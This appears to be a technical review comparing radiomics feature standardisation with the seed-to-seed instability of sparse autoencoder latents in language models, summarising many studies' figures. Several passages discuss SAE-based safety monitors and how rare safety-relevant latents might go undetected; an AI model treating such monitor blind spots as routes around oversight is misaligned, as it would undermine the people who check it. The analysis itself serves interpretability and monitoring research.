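Early radiomics programs often gave different feature values for the same image and outline because their developers had defined the features differently and left much of the processing undocumented. In 2016, research teams from several countries founded the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI) to address this. Aguirre-Meneses, Stoehr-Muñoz and colleagues (2025) describe its work in *Radiomics and the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI)*. The IBSI published exact formulas for more than 150 features, rules for earlier processing steps such as resampling and discretisation, and test images with a reference value for each feature so that developers can check their programs.

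In *Evaluating feature extraction reproducibility across image biomarker standardization initiative‐compliant radiomics platforms*, Shin, Sheen and colleagues (2025) ran three compliant programs on one of these test images, a block of just 5 × 4 × 4 voxels. Of 215 standard features, LIFEx computed 108, PyRadiomics 120 and CERR 172, and only 64 were common to all three. For those 64, the CCC between any two programs was above 0.999.

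That figure is less reassuring than it looks. Shin and colleagues calculated it across all 64 features at once, so the features with the largest values dominate it, and it stayed above 0.999 even though one of the 64 was plainly different. Kurtosis describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. The standard defines it as

kurtosis = μ₄/σ⁴ − 3

where μ₄ is the fourth central moment and σ the standard deviation. PyRadiomics leaves out the −3, so a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3 in PyRadiomics and 0 in the other two programs.

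Programs can also produce different values for the same feature even when IBSI recognises both of their methods. A voxel has neighbours in several directions, and each direction has its own GLCM. LIFEx adds these matrices together and computes each feature once, while PyRadiomics computes the feature for every direction and averages the results.

This can change a feature's value by a factor of two, as an invented example shows. A flat image has alternating dark and light stripes, each one pixel wide. Along the stripes, half of the neighbouring pairs are dark-dark and half are light-light, while across them half are dark-light and half are light-dark. The GLCM feature called energy is the sum of the squared shares of each kind of pair, which is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 in both directions. A program that averages the two directions therefore returns 0.5. A program that combines the matrices first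 has four kinds of pair, each with a share of 0.25, and returns 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Both values are correct, but a threshold chosen with one program would be useless in the other.

Better documentation can solve problems like these, which come from the arithmetic, but it can't make two scanners produce the same image. Jha and colleagues computed all their features with PyRadiomics and the same processing settings, yet only 14 percent of the features agreed well across the three scanners. A separate organisation, the Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance, deals with scanning protocols. Where hospitals can't agree on a protocol, researchers often use statistical corrections such as ComBat.

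The standard also leaves some difficult choices to its users. IBSI recommends resampling to cubic voxels but warns that this either adds artificial detail or loses real detail. Zhang and colleagues decided against resampling because both of their scans had identical voxels. The standard is also weak on filtered images, which Aguirre-Meneses and colleagues class as only partly standardised. Of the 108 features that remained in the study by Jha and colleagues, 105 came from filtered images. Similarly, only 22 of 292 stable features in *Phantom-based evaluation of radiomics feature stability for low-dose CT lung cancer screening* came from the original image.

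### How far the comparison with neural networks goes

Some medical studies have tested neural network features directly. *Pretreatment Computed Tomography-Based Machine Learning Models to Predict Outcomes in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* measured 851 radiomic features and the outputs of six standard image networks on CT scans of liver cancer, then altered the images and outlines slightly. At an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) cut-off of 0.85, 84 percent of the radiomic features were robust, compared with 39 percent of the outputs from the best network and 8 percent from the worst.

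In lung cancer, *Assessing the robustness of radiomics/deep learning approach in the identification of efficacy* found that two networks handled rotated images well but not altered outlines, while two others showed the reverse. Both studies simulated the disturbances on a computer, so they do not show how stable the features would be in a real rescan. They also tested the networks' own output units rather than directions found by a probe or an SAE.

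The analogy with radiomics works best for a frozen monitor, where a model update corresponds to a new scanner. Like the features that Duong and colleagues measured, the monitor could give consistent scores within each version of a model, but its typical score could differ between versions.

To check for this, a developer could use a fixed set of texts as a phantom, running them through every version and comparing the scores. The water sphere shows why these texts need to resemble the ones the monitor will be used on. As with the check for tumour volume, the developer could also test whether a feature is stable only because it tracks something simple, such as the length of the text.

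Random error between repeat scans in radiomics has no close counterpart in a frozen network. A patient breathes and moves between two scans, but a frozen network that receives the same text twice computes the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. Measuring a frozen latent twice would therefore give almost perfect agreement, which would be uninformative. Chance enters earlier, during SAE training.

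IBSI's reference values depend on formulas fixed in advance, but each SAE run produces new definitions, so researchers can't copy the approach directly. Publishing the encoder and decoder weights lets anyone compute the same latent on the same model, but it doesn't provide a reference value for a second run, whose dictionary may not contain that latent.

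## Do two runs of the same method find the same features?

When two large SAEs are trained on the same model with different random seeds, more than half of the latents in one can have no match in the other. If SAEs simply listed the features a model contains, changing the seed should make almost no difference.

### Nine runs on a small model

Paulo and Belrose ran their main test on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of a feedforward block in one layer, using 8 billion tokens from the model's training data. Only 42 percent of latents had a counterpart in the other SAE under a strict test that compared both encoder and decoder vectors. In an earlier blog post about the same experiment, EleutherAI, the research group where both of them work, reported 53 percent under what appears to be the same rule. Paulo and Belrose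 don't explain the difference in the later paper.

A latent with no counterpart in one other run might have one in a third, so Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs and counted the latents with no counterpart in any of the other eight. About 35 percent were unique to their run. If every latent had the same 42 percent chance of a match in each new run, only about 1 percent would have gone unmatched in all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). The same latents must therefore go unmatched repeatedly. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline in unique latents better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would stay unique however many seeds one added, although nine runs are few for such an extrapolation.

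How often a latent is active explains part of this. The most active latents tended to have counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and the least active tended to have none. But many unmatched latents were active more often than latents that recurred in every SAE, so frequency alone predicts poorly whether a latent will recur.

Some of the unmatched latents have clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write an explanation of each latent and then use the explanation to distinguish 100 texts that activate the latent from 100 that don't. Guessing would score 0.5, and the average latent scored 0.72. Latents that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but a fair number of those found in only one run also scored well. One was active on "the" and other common words in legal and formal documents, and its explanation scored 0.91. Its assigned partner in the other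 SAE, at a similarity of 0.27, was a latent for punctuation and short connecting words that scored 0.46. Someone who had trained only that other SAE might never have noticed the legal latent.

However, a high explanation score shows only that a latent follows some recognisable pattern in the text, which the model may not use. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* applies a similar scoring method to SAEs trained on a GPT-2 that has random weights and so has learned nothing about language. The latents of these SAEs can also score highly.

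### Dictionary size

The SAE on Llama 3 8B that showed 30 percent agreement had about 131,000 latents. Both the model and the dictionary were larger than in the Pythia test, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Agreement also fell when Paulo and Belrose kept the model fixed and increased only the number of latents, so dictionary size probably explains at least part of the drop.

A more lenient test shows the same trend. EleutherAI dropped the minimum cosine similarity and checked only whether the encoder and decoder matchings paired each latent with the same partner. At 131,000 latents, the two matchings still disagreed for more than 30 percent of latents. Matching at that size took eight hours and over 300 GB of memory, and the group did not test larger SAEs. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has about 260 times as many latents, so these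 results raise concern about its stability across runs but don't measure it.

The 15-latent SAE in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* is at the other extreme. It uses activations from a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step, averaged over each sentence instead of taken at each token. Its five seeds gave a mean cosine of 0.89, along with the 93 percent match rate already mentioned. An SAE with only 15 directions has to find the broadest differences between sentences, and there are probably few equally good ways to do that. The result is reassuring for someone who wants a short list of reasoning steps, but it is very weak evidence about a dictionary with thousands of times as many entries.

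### The type of SAE

Earlier results had shown much better agreement between runs. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 small and found similar features with two different seeds. Paulo and Belrose attribute this kind of result to smaller dictionaries and a different architecture. Size is an unlikely explanation here, because the SAEs began with 46,080 latents and still used about 26,000 after training, not far from the 32,768 in the Pythia test. The L1 penalty is a more likely explanation, although Braun and colleagues also used a more lenient measure, the cosine with the nearest latent.

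Braun and colleagues also tested a second kind of SAE, trained to preserve the language model's final output instead of the activation at one layer. Its features differed greatly between seeds. When they added a training term that also kept the activations at later layers close to the originals, the features again agreed between seeds. Evidently, many different sets of features can produce the same output, so training on the output alone does not favor any one of them.

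*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares several types of SAE under the same conditions, with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. As before, "stable" means a match in at least 95 percent of other runs and "unstable" means a match in at most 5 percent. Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
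|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

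The L1 penalty gives by far the most stable dictionaries, but with about 60 active latents per token, the L1 version explains 6 percentage points less of the variance than TopK. In the second and third rows, where the two have nearly equal reconstruction, the L1 version is still more stable, but it needs almost three times as many active latents, which makes each activation harder to interpret.

Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK does worse because it is discontinuous. A tiny change in an activation can push one latent out of the top k and let another in, which may make training harder and create more local optima where it can get stuck. But JumpReLU is also discontinuous, since each latent jumps from zero to its threshold, yet it has only about a third as many unstable latents as TopK at similar sparsity and reconstruction. Discontinuity therefore can't be the whole explanation.

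With TopK, a larger k improves reconstruction but lowers agreement between runs. Lim and colleagues found a much steeper drop in agreement than the table shows. After 1 billion training tokens, about 64 percent of latents were stable by their looser definition at k = 64, 56 percent at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256. A plausible reason is that when more latents are active per token, there are more ways to divide the same activation among them.

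### More training

Two runs agree more when they are trained for longer, but the gains shrink. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the share of unstable features in a TopK dictionary fell at first and levelled off at about 8 percent by 10 billion training tokens, while the share of stable features was still rising slowly.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much data the dictionary needs compared with the reconstruction. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B, and matched each one to a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even at the smaller budgets. The share of latents that passed the strict matching test rose much more slowly:

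| Training tokens | ReLU with L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

BatchTopK, which applies the limit k on average across a batch of tokens, behaves almost exactly like TopK in seed tests. A developer who stops training when the reconstruction error stops falling could end up with a dictionary that is still changing a lot.

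Even these percentages may be too high. Ghosh and colleagues show three example pairs of matched latents, and in two of them the latents have the same position in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). This would almost never happen by chance among thousands of latents, so the runs probably shared their starting weights. Different seeds would probably have lowered the agreement further.

EleutherAI at first suspected that absorption causes runs to find different features, since which latent absorbs what could differ between runs. Paulo and Belrose later doubted that this is the main cause, because longer training makes absorption worse but leads runs with different seeds to learn more similar features.

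### Which latents come back

The 96 runs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used the TopK SAEs with k = 64 from the table above. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so a typical pair of runs shared about three quarters of their latents. This is well above the 42 percent on Pythia, but the matching test is looser and the dictionaries are half the size.

About 52 percent of the latents came back in at least 95 percent of the runs, 10 percent came back in at most 5 percent, and relatively few came back in about half. The nine Pythia runs had suggested the same pattern.

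Stable latents were active on 0.44 percent of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18 percent. There are also about five times as many stable latents as unstable ones, so of the 64 latents active on a typical token, roughly 38 are stable and 3 are unstable.

The experiment compared the importance of stable and unstable latents by masking them, which means setting their values to zero. Unstable latents are active less often, so four were masked for every stable one. This more than makes up for the difference, since four unstable latents have a combined activation rate of 4 × 0.18 = 0.72 percent. Masking the stable latents still did far more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. Part of the gap may arise because stable latents reach high values more often, and the procedure adjusts for how often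 latents are active but not how strongly. This hardly matters for explaining the model's behaviour, because strength is part of what a latent contributes.

Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. A language model wrote explanations for the latents, and the comparison kept only the explanations that predicted activation well. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of explanations for unstable latents and 11 percent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 percent for unstable latents and 32 percent for stable ones. A typical unstable latent is active on words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one is active on reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". GPT-5 saw 100 explanations labelled by group, without being told what the labels meant, and then classified 100 new ones with 88 percent accuracy.

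This tendency is a poor guide to whether a single latent is stable. There are so many more stable latents that most of the latents with "substring" in their explanation are stable, roughly 740 out of 1,140 in the two groups.

The link with frequency is a concern for safety monitoring. Requests for help with building a weapon are very rare in ordinary web text, so a latent for them would probably be active on far fewer than 0.18 percent of tokens, and a new seed could easily fail to find it. None of these studies examined safety-related latents separately, so this evidence doesn't show whether they follow the general pattern.

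### The same space along different directions

When a latent fails to reappear, the new dictionary may lack its information altogether, or it may contain the same information divided up in another way. An example in three dimensions shows how the second case can arise. Suppose that the first run learns decoder vectors along the three axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and that the second run learns these:

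b₁ = (2/3, 2/3, −1/3)

b₂ = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

b₃ = (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

Each of these vectors has length 1, so its cosine with an axis is simply the matching coordinate. The largest is 2/3, or 0.67. At the usual cut-off of 0.7, no latent in either dictionary has a match, and the measured agreement is zero. Yet the two sets span exactly the same space, and either can be written in terms of the other. The first axis, for example, is

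(1, 0, 0) = (2/3)b₁ + (2/3)b₂ − (1/3)b₃

A slightly lower cut-off would not solve the problem, because the cosines can be much smaller in more dimensions. In 16 dimensions, one can choose a complete set of perpendicular vectors in which none has a cosine above 0.25 with any axis.

The sparsity penalty sometimes settles which set is better, but not always. Both dictionaries rebuild the activation (1, 1, 1), where all three concepts are equally present, with three latents at a value of 1, so the L1 penalty is the same. This is true of every activation that both can rebuild without negative values, because each set of vectors adds up to (1, 1, 1). If the three concepts always occur together in similar amounts, both dictionaries do equally well in training, and which one a run finds depends on the seed.

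Suppose a text contains only the first concept, so its activation is (1, 0, 0). The first dictionary can represent it with one latent. The second would need a value of −1/3 for b₃, but latents can't be negative. Enough texts like this would push training towards the axes. By this reasoning, the ambiguity should last longest among concepts that rarely appear alone, or that appear too rarely for training to separate them.

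*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tests whether the unstable latents in the GPT-2 dictionaries lie in the same subspace from run to run. The main evidence is that the directions that best summarise the unstable decoder vectors of one run summarise those of other runs almost as well. A linear classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from one run's decoder vectors also worked about equally well on another run. Unstable latents therefore keep turning up in the same part of the space, which would not happen if they were just random leftovers from training.

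That part of the space is large, however. The paper measures its size by effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors fills. Unstable latents fill 59 to 65 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for stable ones, though some of this difference may arise because there are fewer unstable latents. Even 59 percent is about 450 dimensions, and any two subspaces of that size must share at least 132 dimensions, whatever the data. Knowing that a lost latent lies somewhere in those 450 dimensions is little help in finding it.

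A synthetic test gives cleaner evidence that crowding features into a small shared subspace can by itself make them unstable. Of the test's 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 point in general directions and the other 20 all lie in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but the 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25. This doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model has the same cause.

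He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, found something similar in a different part of a network. They trained SAEs on the unembedding matrix of the language model Qwen3.5-2B, which converts the final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary, using one row per token. They used three seeds, which also changed the order of the data. Matched decoder vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.31 to 0.34 with 65,536 latents, and 0.52 to 0.55 with half as many.

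They then took the 12 tokens most strongly linked to a latent and looked for them in another run. Up to three latents from that run together covered a median of 83 to 90 percent of those tokens, compared with 25 percent for random groups of tokens. The information in a single latent from one run is often spread over two or three latents in another.

He and colleagues also took pairs of competing words, such as "bug" and "insect", and collected the tokens linked to the latents that favour each word. A new run recovered 72 to 75 percent of the tokens on which two earlier runs had agreed, compared with 43 to 49 percent for a simple nearest-neighbour method. But tokens on which two runs already agree are the easy ones to recover. The full groups overlapped much less, with only 21 to 24 percent of the combined tokens appearing in both.

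### A useful decomposition or a shared core?

Paulo and Belrose view an SAE as a useful decomposition, not a complete list of features. The effect of dictionary size is probably the best argument for this view. If SAEs were approaching a complete list, larger ones should agree more across runs, but they agree less. The results of Ghosh and colleagues also support this view, since dictionaries with few latents in common could reconstruct the activations about equally well. *PhysSAE* takes the same view of networks that solve physics equations, and interprets a mean matched cosine of about 0.35 as a sign of different but equally valid decompositions.

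The 96 GPT-2 runs suggest a less sceptical reading, in which SAEs share many of their latents and differ mainly in the less important ones. About half of the latents reappeared in almost every run, and these carried most of the information that mattered for the model's predictions. Far fewer latents were stable on an untrained GPT-2, which suggests that the shared latents also depend on what the model has learned.

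This reading can also explain the effect of size. Extra latents may go mostly to rare patterns that the data barely determine, so the core becomes a smaller percentage of the total without losing any features. Thirty percent of 131,000 latents is about 39,000, while 42 percent of 32,768 is about 14,000. These figures come from different models, so they can't prove this explanation, but they show that a lower percentage needn't mean fewer shared features.

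I'd be wrong to leave the core there as the model's own list.

All 96 runs used the same loss, dictionary size and texts, so they share any biases those choices introduce. For example, a latent that absorbs cases from a more general one could do so in every run and count as perfectly stable. The share of stable latents also depends on the type of SAE. On the same GPT-2 layer, it was 81 percent with an L1 penalty and 52 percent with TopK, so at most one of these figures can be the share of "true" features. The evidence supports a stable core of features for a given type and size of SAE, but it doesn't show that this core belongs to the model itself.

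The cause of the remaining disagreement is still unclear. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same dictionary as the data grow. The two conditions that matter most here are that training reaches the best solution and that there is only one best solution, apart from the order of the latents. The second condition is called identifiability.

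Paulo and Belrose think the first condition fails because runs get stuck in different local optima. In the rotated example, the second condition fails because both dictionaries are equally good, so even perfect training could end at either. Better optimisation would help in the first case but not in the second, which needs a loss or a set of texts that favours one dictionary.

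## Can feature discovery be made reproducible?

Several groups have changed SAE training so that runs with different seeds agree more. On small models, the best methods reach a mean cosine similarity of about 0.85 between matched latents, but none produces the same dictionary in two runs. Even perfect agreement would not show that the features are correct, because a method can return the same wrong features every time.

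### Four causes of disagreement

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, attributes the many local optima of an SAE's loss to the limited number of latents. With an L1 penalty, one can rewrite the training problem in terms of how similar each pair of training activations' codes are, where an activation's code is its list of latent values. The rewritten loss is convex, so every local optimum is global as long as the dictionary has at least N(N + 1)/2 latents for N activations. For a billion activations, that is about 5 × 10¹⁷ latents. Real dictionaries are far smaller, so training can get stuck in a local optimum that isn't global.

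The encoder adds errors of its own. Finding the best sparse code for an activation requires a search over combinations of latents, but an SAE replaces that search with one matrix multiplication and a cut-off. *Beyond SAEs* measured the resulting error on synthetic activations built from 3,072 known directions. A ReLU SAE learned the directions almost perfectly, with a mean cosine of 0.98, but its codes had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Keeping the same dictionary and solving for each code separately raised the correlation to almost 0.98. During training, every update to the dictionary relies on the encoder's flawed codes, which may well make the dictionaries from different runs differ more.

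Some concepts occupy several dimensions and can be described by many equally good sets of directions. The random seed determines which set a run learns, as in the earlier example of rotated dictionaries.

Other concepts are too rare for runs to find consistently. Song and colleagues generated data from clusters of features with unequal frequencies and found that a cluster's share of the latents grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a cluster ten times as common as another gets about 25 times as many latents. The rare cluster has too few latents to represent all its features, and runs can differ in which ones they learn. On Pythia-160M, matched latents that were active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had a mean cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most active group. These groups were small, with only 127 and 33 latents respectively.

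### When the data determine the dictionary

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give a formal definition of identifiability. Take two SAEs with k active latents per input, trained independently on data from the same source, with encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′. The SAE is nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, some reordering Π of the latents (which may also flip signs) gives

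‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D and ‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z

for almost every activation x. Both the directions and the codes have to agree. The definition puts no ceiling on the errors ε_D and ε_z, so it is only informative when they are small.

Classical dictionary learning, the older statistical method behind SAEs, has this property under strict conditions. The theorem that Song and colleagues use requires every activation to be an exact sum of at most k directions, and both dictionaries to reproduce it exactly. The data must also contain enough different combinations of directions, and two different sparse codes must never produce the same activation (the spark condition).

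A two-dimensional dictionary shows how the spark condition can fail. Suppose it contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), and each code may use two latents. The activation (2, 1) is then 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), but it is also 1 × (1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71). Two runs could therefore learn exactly this dictionary and still identify different concepts in the same activation. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that a perfectly stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes.

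The theorem also requires an enormous amount of data. It guarantees a unique answer from a suitable set of k × C(n, k)² examples, where n is the number of latents and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 16 latents with 3 active, that is 940,800 examples. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, the number has more than 360 digits, so the theorem offers no practical guarantee for an SAE on a real language model. Far fewer examples can be enough in practice. In the small test by Song and colleagues, TopK SAEs recovered the 16 features with a mean cosine of 0.97 from 50,000 examples.

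Nelson and colleagues replace the spark condition with one that a developer can check:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The condition means that a code z and the vector Dz it produces have nearly the same length, which is true when the latents in use are close to perpendicular. It has to hold only for sets of latents that appear in the codes of two actual inputs. If the data are also varied enough, for example because no two latents always occur together, the differences between runs shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. In the paper's tests on real models, however, the squared error was 0.15 to 0.24 for activations of length 1, so the guarantee may be loose.

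### Redesigning the SAE

The least invasive way to make feature discovery more reproducible is to measure agreement between runs and choose the settings that raise it. Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report agreement as routinely as reconstruction error. They trained several types of SAE with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, using three seeds for each, and TopK reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. They take this as evidence that disagreement is avoidable. The figure is somewhat inflated because they kept the settings with the highest PW-MCC for each type.

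Their ranking also conflicts with the GPT-2 results, where SAEs with an L1 penalty were much more stable than TopK SAEs. On Pythia, the L1 version scored lower than TopK. It had more latents that were hardly ever active, and these lower an average taken over the whole dictionary. In the small synthetic test, which had only eight dimensions, it scored 0.63 against the true features, close to what random directions would score.

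Nelson and colleagues changed the SAE to bring it closer to their conditions. Their signed version of TopK keeps the k values with the largest magnitude, positive or negative, so one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. They then added a penalty that pushes latents that are active together towards right angles, followed by an encoder that refines each code over five steps.

On synthetic data with 4,096 known directions, the mean cosine between runs rose from 0.61 for ordinary TopK to 0.94 for the signed version and 0.999 with all three changes. This test favours signed latents because the true codes contained negative values, which ordinary TopK can represent only by using two latents for each direction. The gains on real activations were smaller. In the table, "overlap" is the share of latents, after matching between runs, active in either run's code that are active in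 both.

| Design | Pythia-160M: cosine | Pythia-160M: overlap | DINOv2: cosine | DINOv2: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Signed TopK | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Signed, with penalty | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Signed, with penalty and multistep encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

Each code has 40 active latents, so an overlap of 0.40 means that two runs share about 23 of them, and 0.63 means about 31. On Pythia, the whole improvement comes from the signed latents, and the penalty reverses part of it. The multistep encoder gave the best reconstruction but the worst agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the optimisation, which is consistent with a loss that has many local minima.

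*Beyond SAEs* removes the encoder altogether. Its method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), finds the code of each activation by looking for the non-negative z that minimises

½‖x − Dz − c‖² + λ‖z‖₁

with the current dictionary D and offset c. This takes many small steps for every activation. Because the L1 penalty shrinks the values, ConSDL then keeps the selected latents and refits their values without the penalty. Only after that does it update the dictionary, holding the codes fixed. An extra penalty discourages latents that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

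The tests covered two image models and two language models, with three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. On average, ConSDL's matched latents had a cosine of 0.84, and their values had a correlation of 0.78. The cosine was 18 percent above the average of six types of SAE, but only 2 percent above the best type. The correlation was 36 percent above the average and 13 percent above the best type, so ConSDL's main advantage is in the consistency of the latents' values. It can also find many more recurring latents than some SAEs. On the image model CLIP, with 12,288 latents, about 9,000 ConSDL latents had a cosine above 0.7 with their counterparts in other runs, compared with 4,000 for a ReLU SAE.

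A redundant dictionary can look more reproducible than a good one when judged by mean cosine. In these tests, the mean cosine on CLIP was 0.78 with the penalty on similar latents and 0.85 without it, but without the penalty, 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were near-copies of others. The score fell once the researchers removed the copies.

ConSDL also makes training slower, and nobody has yet shown that its gains carry over to models with billions of parameters.

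### Constraining the directions, changing the text and pooling runs

An ordinary SAE can place a direction anywhere in activation space. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict it to weighted averages of real activations:

D = WA

Here each row of A is an activation, each row of D is a direction, and each row of W holds non-negative weights that add up to 1. A relaxed version allows small departures from these weighted averages, which improves reconstruction. On DINOv2, ordinary TopK SAEs trained with different seeds had a mean cosine similarity of about 0.5 between matched directions. Classical dictionary learning was more stable, and archetypal SAEs were about as stable as it was. Fel and colleagues took the 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts survive a change of seed, but an average alone can't show that.

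*Ablating Archetypes* questions where this stability comes from. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports trying archetypal SAEs on text without getting competitive reconstruction.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected instead that the instability comes from the text used to train the sparse autoencoder. If that text is unlike anything the model has learned from, the model's activations may be erratic, and latents fitted to them may arise by chance. *FaithfulSAE* therefore uses text that the model itself generates, starting from only the marker that opens a document.

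On Pythia 2.8B, 29 percent of latents matched across two seeds with text the model had generated itself, compared with 13 to 22 percent for three collections of instructions and answers, a format this base model had not been tuned on. On Pythia 1.4B, self-generated text did about as well as two of those collections. When self-generated text was compared with two collections of ordinary web text on five other models, it gave a lower share of matched latents in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 4 percentage points. Avoiding text unlike what the model was trained on seems to be enough, and most developers already do this by using web data.

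Pooling combines several runs because single runs differ. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* collects the decoder vectors from several seeds, drops any with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool, and estimates how often each remaining latent reappears. It then uses the 16,384 most recurrent latents as the starting point for a new SAE, which is trained briefly on about 2 million tokens.

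A modest number of source runs was enough to produce a dictionary that had few unstable latents and explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. This is the best evidence that a dictionary can be made more stable without making reconstruction much worse, whereas switching from TopK to an L1 penalty improves stability but worsens reconstruction. Starting from the least recurrent latents gave worse results than starting from random directions. Some of the dictionary's stability is expected, since the procedure selects latents that had recurred. Some of the selected latents also drifted towards lower reappearance probabilities during the final training, so some directions that don't recur seem to give a lower loss.

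Pooling also adds to the earlier concern about rare latents, because a latent for a rare but dangerous request is among the first that the selection would discard.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Runs can agree on features that misdescribe the network. A program that always returned the same list of random directions would have a PW-MCC of 1. Serious methods don't do that, but their training objective can bias every run in the same way. Dorrell proves that in an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when some other latent is also active. Many real concepts break this rule. For example, digits in base64, a way of writing data as plain text, occur only where base64 occurs. A network might well represent both base64 and its digits, but an optimal dictionary cannot have a latent for each. It instead divides base64 into narrower latents, such as digits and letters. Better optimisation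 would make runs agree on this division, but it would not make the division a more accurate description of the network.

Good reconstruction does not rule out such errors. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67 percent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes, did about as badly, while TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the directions.

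With more realistic, uneven frequencies, all four types explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. Korznikov and colleagues did not compare seeds in this test, so it does not show whether the wrong latents would have recurred. The gap between TopK and BatchTopK may be specific to the synthetic data, because the two had nearly identical stability and reconstruction on real GPT-2 activations.

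### Tests with a known answer

Synthetic data also provide the main reply to the objection, since they let researchers check whether runs that agree are also accurate. Geometry explains part of the link between accuracy and agreement, because accurate runs must agree, at least when the dictionary has no spare latents. If two latents from different runs both have a cosine of 0.95 with the same true direction, each lies within about 18 degrees of it. They are then within 37 degrees of each other, so their cosine with each other is at least 0.80.

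In synthetic tests, runs that agree more with each other also tend to recover the true features more accurately. *Beyond SAEs* compared seven methods in 16 synthetic settings, with 3,072 to 12,288 true directions whose frequencies ranged from equal to very uneven. Agreement between seeds had a correlation with recovery of 0.90 for the directions and 0.99 for the codes. ConSDL recovered both almost perfectly in all 16 settings, but TopK's mean cosine similarity with the true directions fell from 0.98 with 3,072 equally common directions to 0.18 with 12,288. Song and colleagues found that agreement and recovery also fall together when the dictionary is too small. With 80 latents for 800 features, recovery was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60.

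This is good evidence that agreement is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The synthetic activations in these tests are sparse sums of fixed directions, as the methods assume. The tests in *Beyond SAEs* also choose the active directions independently, so they include no cases like base64 and its digits, where Dorrell predicts a shared error.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* carries the argument to real models, where nobody knows the true features. It assumes that every activation is an exact sparse sum of "atoms" and that the inputs cover enough combinations of them. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary can describe all activations exactly with fewer active latents, and any smaller dictionary that does so must sometimes use at least twice as many. A second theorem concerns dictionaries too small to hold every atom. Number the atoms from the most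 to the least common, and let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom i is active. A well-trained dictionary with m latents recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C(p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + …)

where C is a constant. Common atoms therefore come first, and rare ones have to wait for a larger dictionary.

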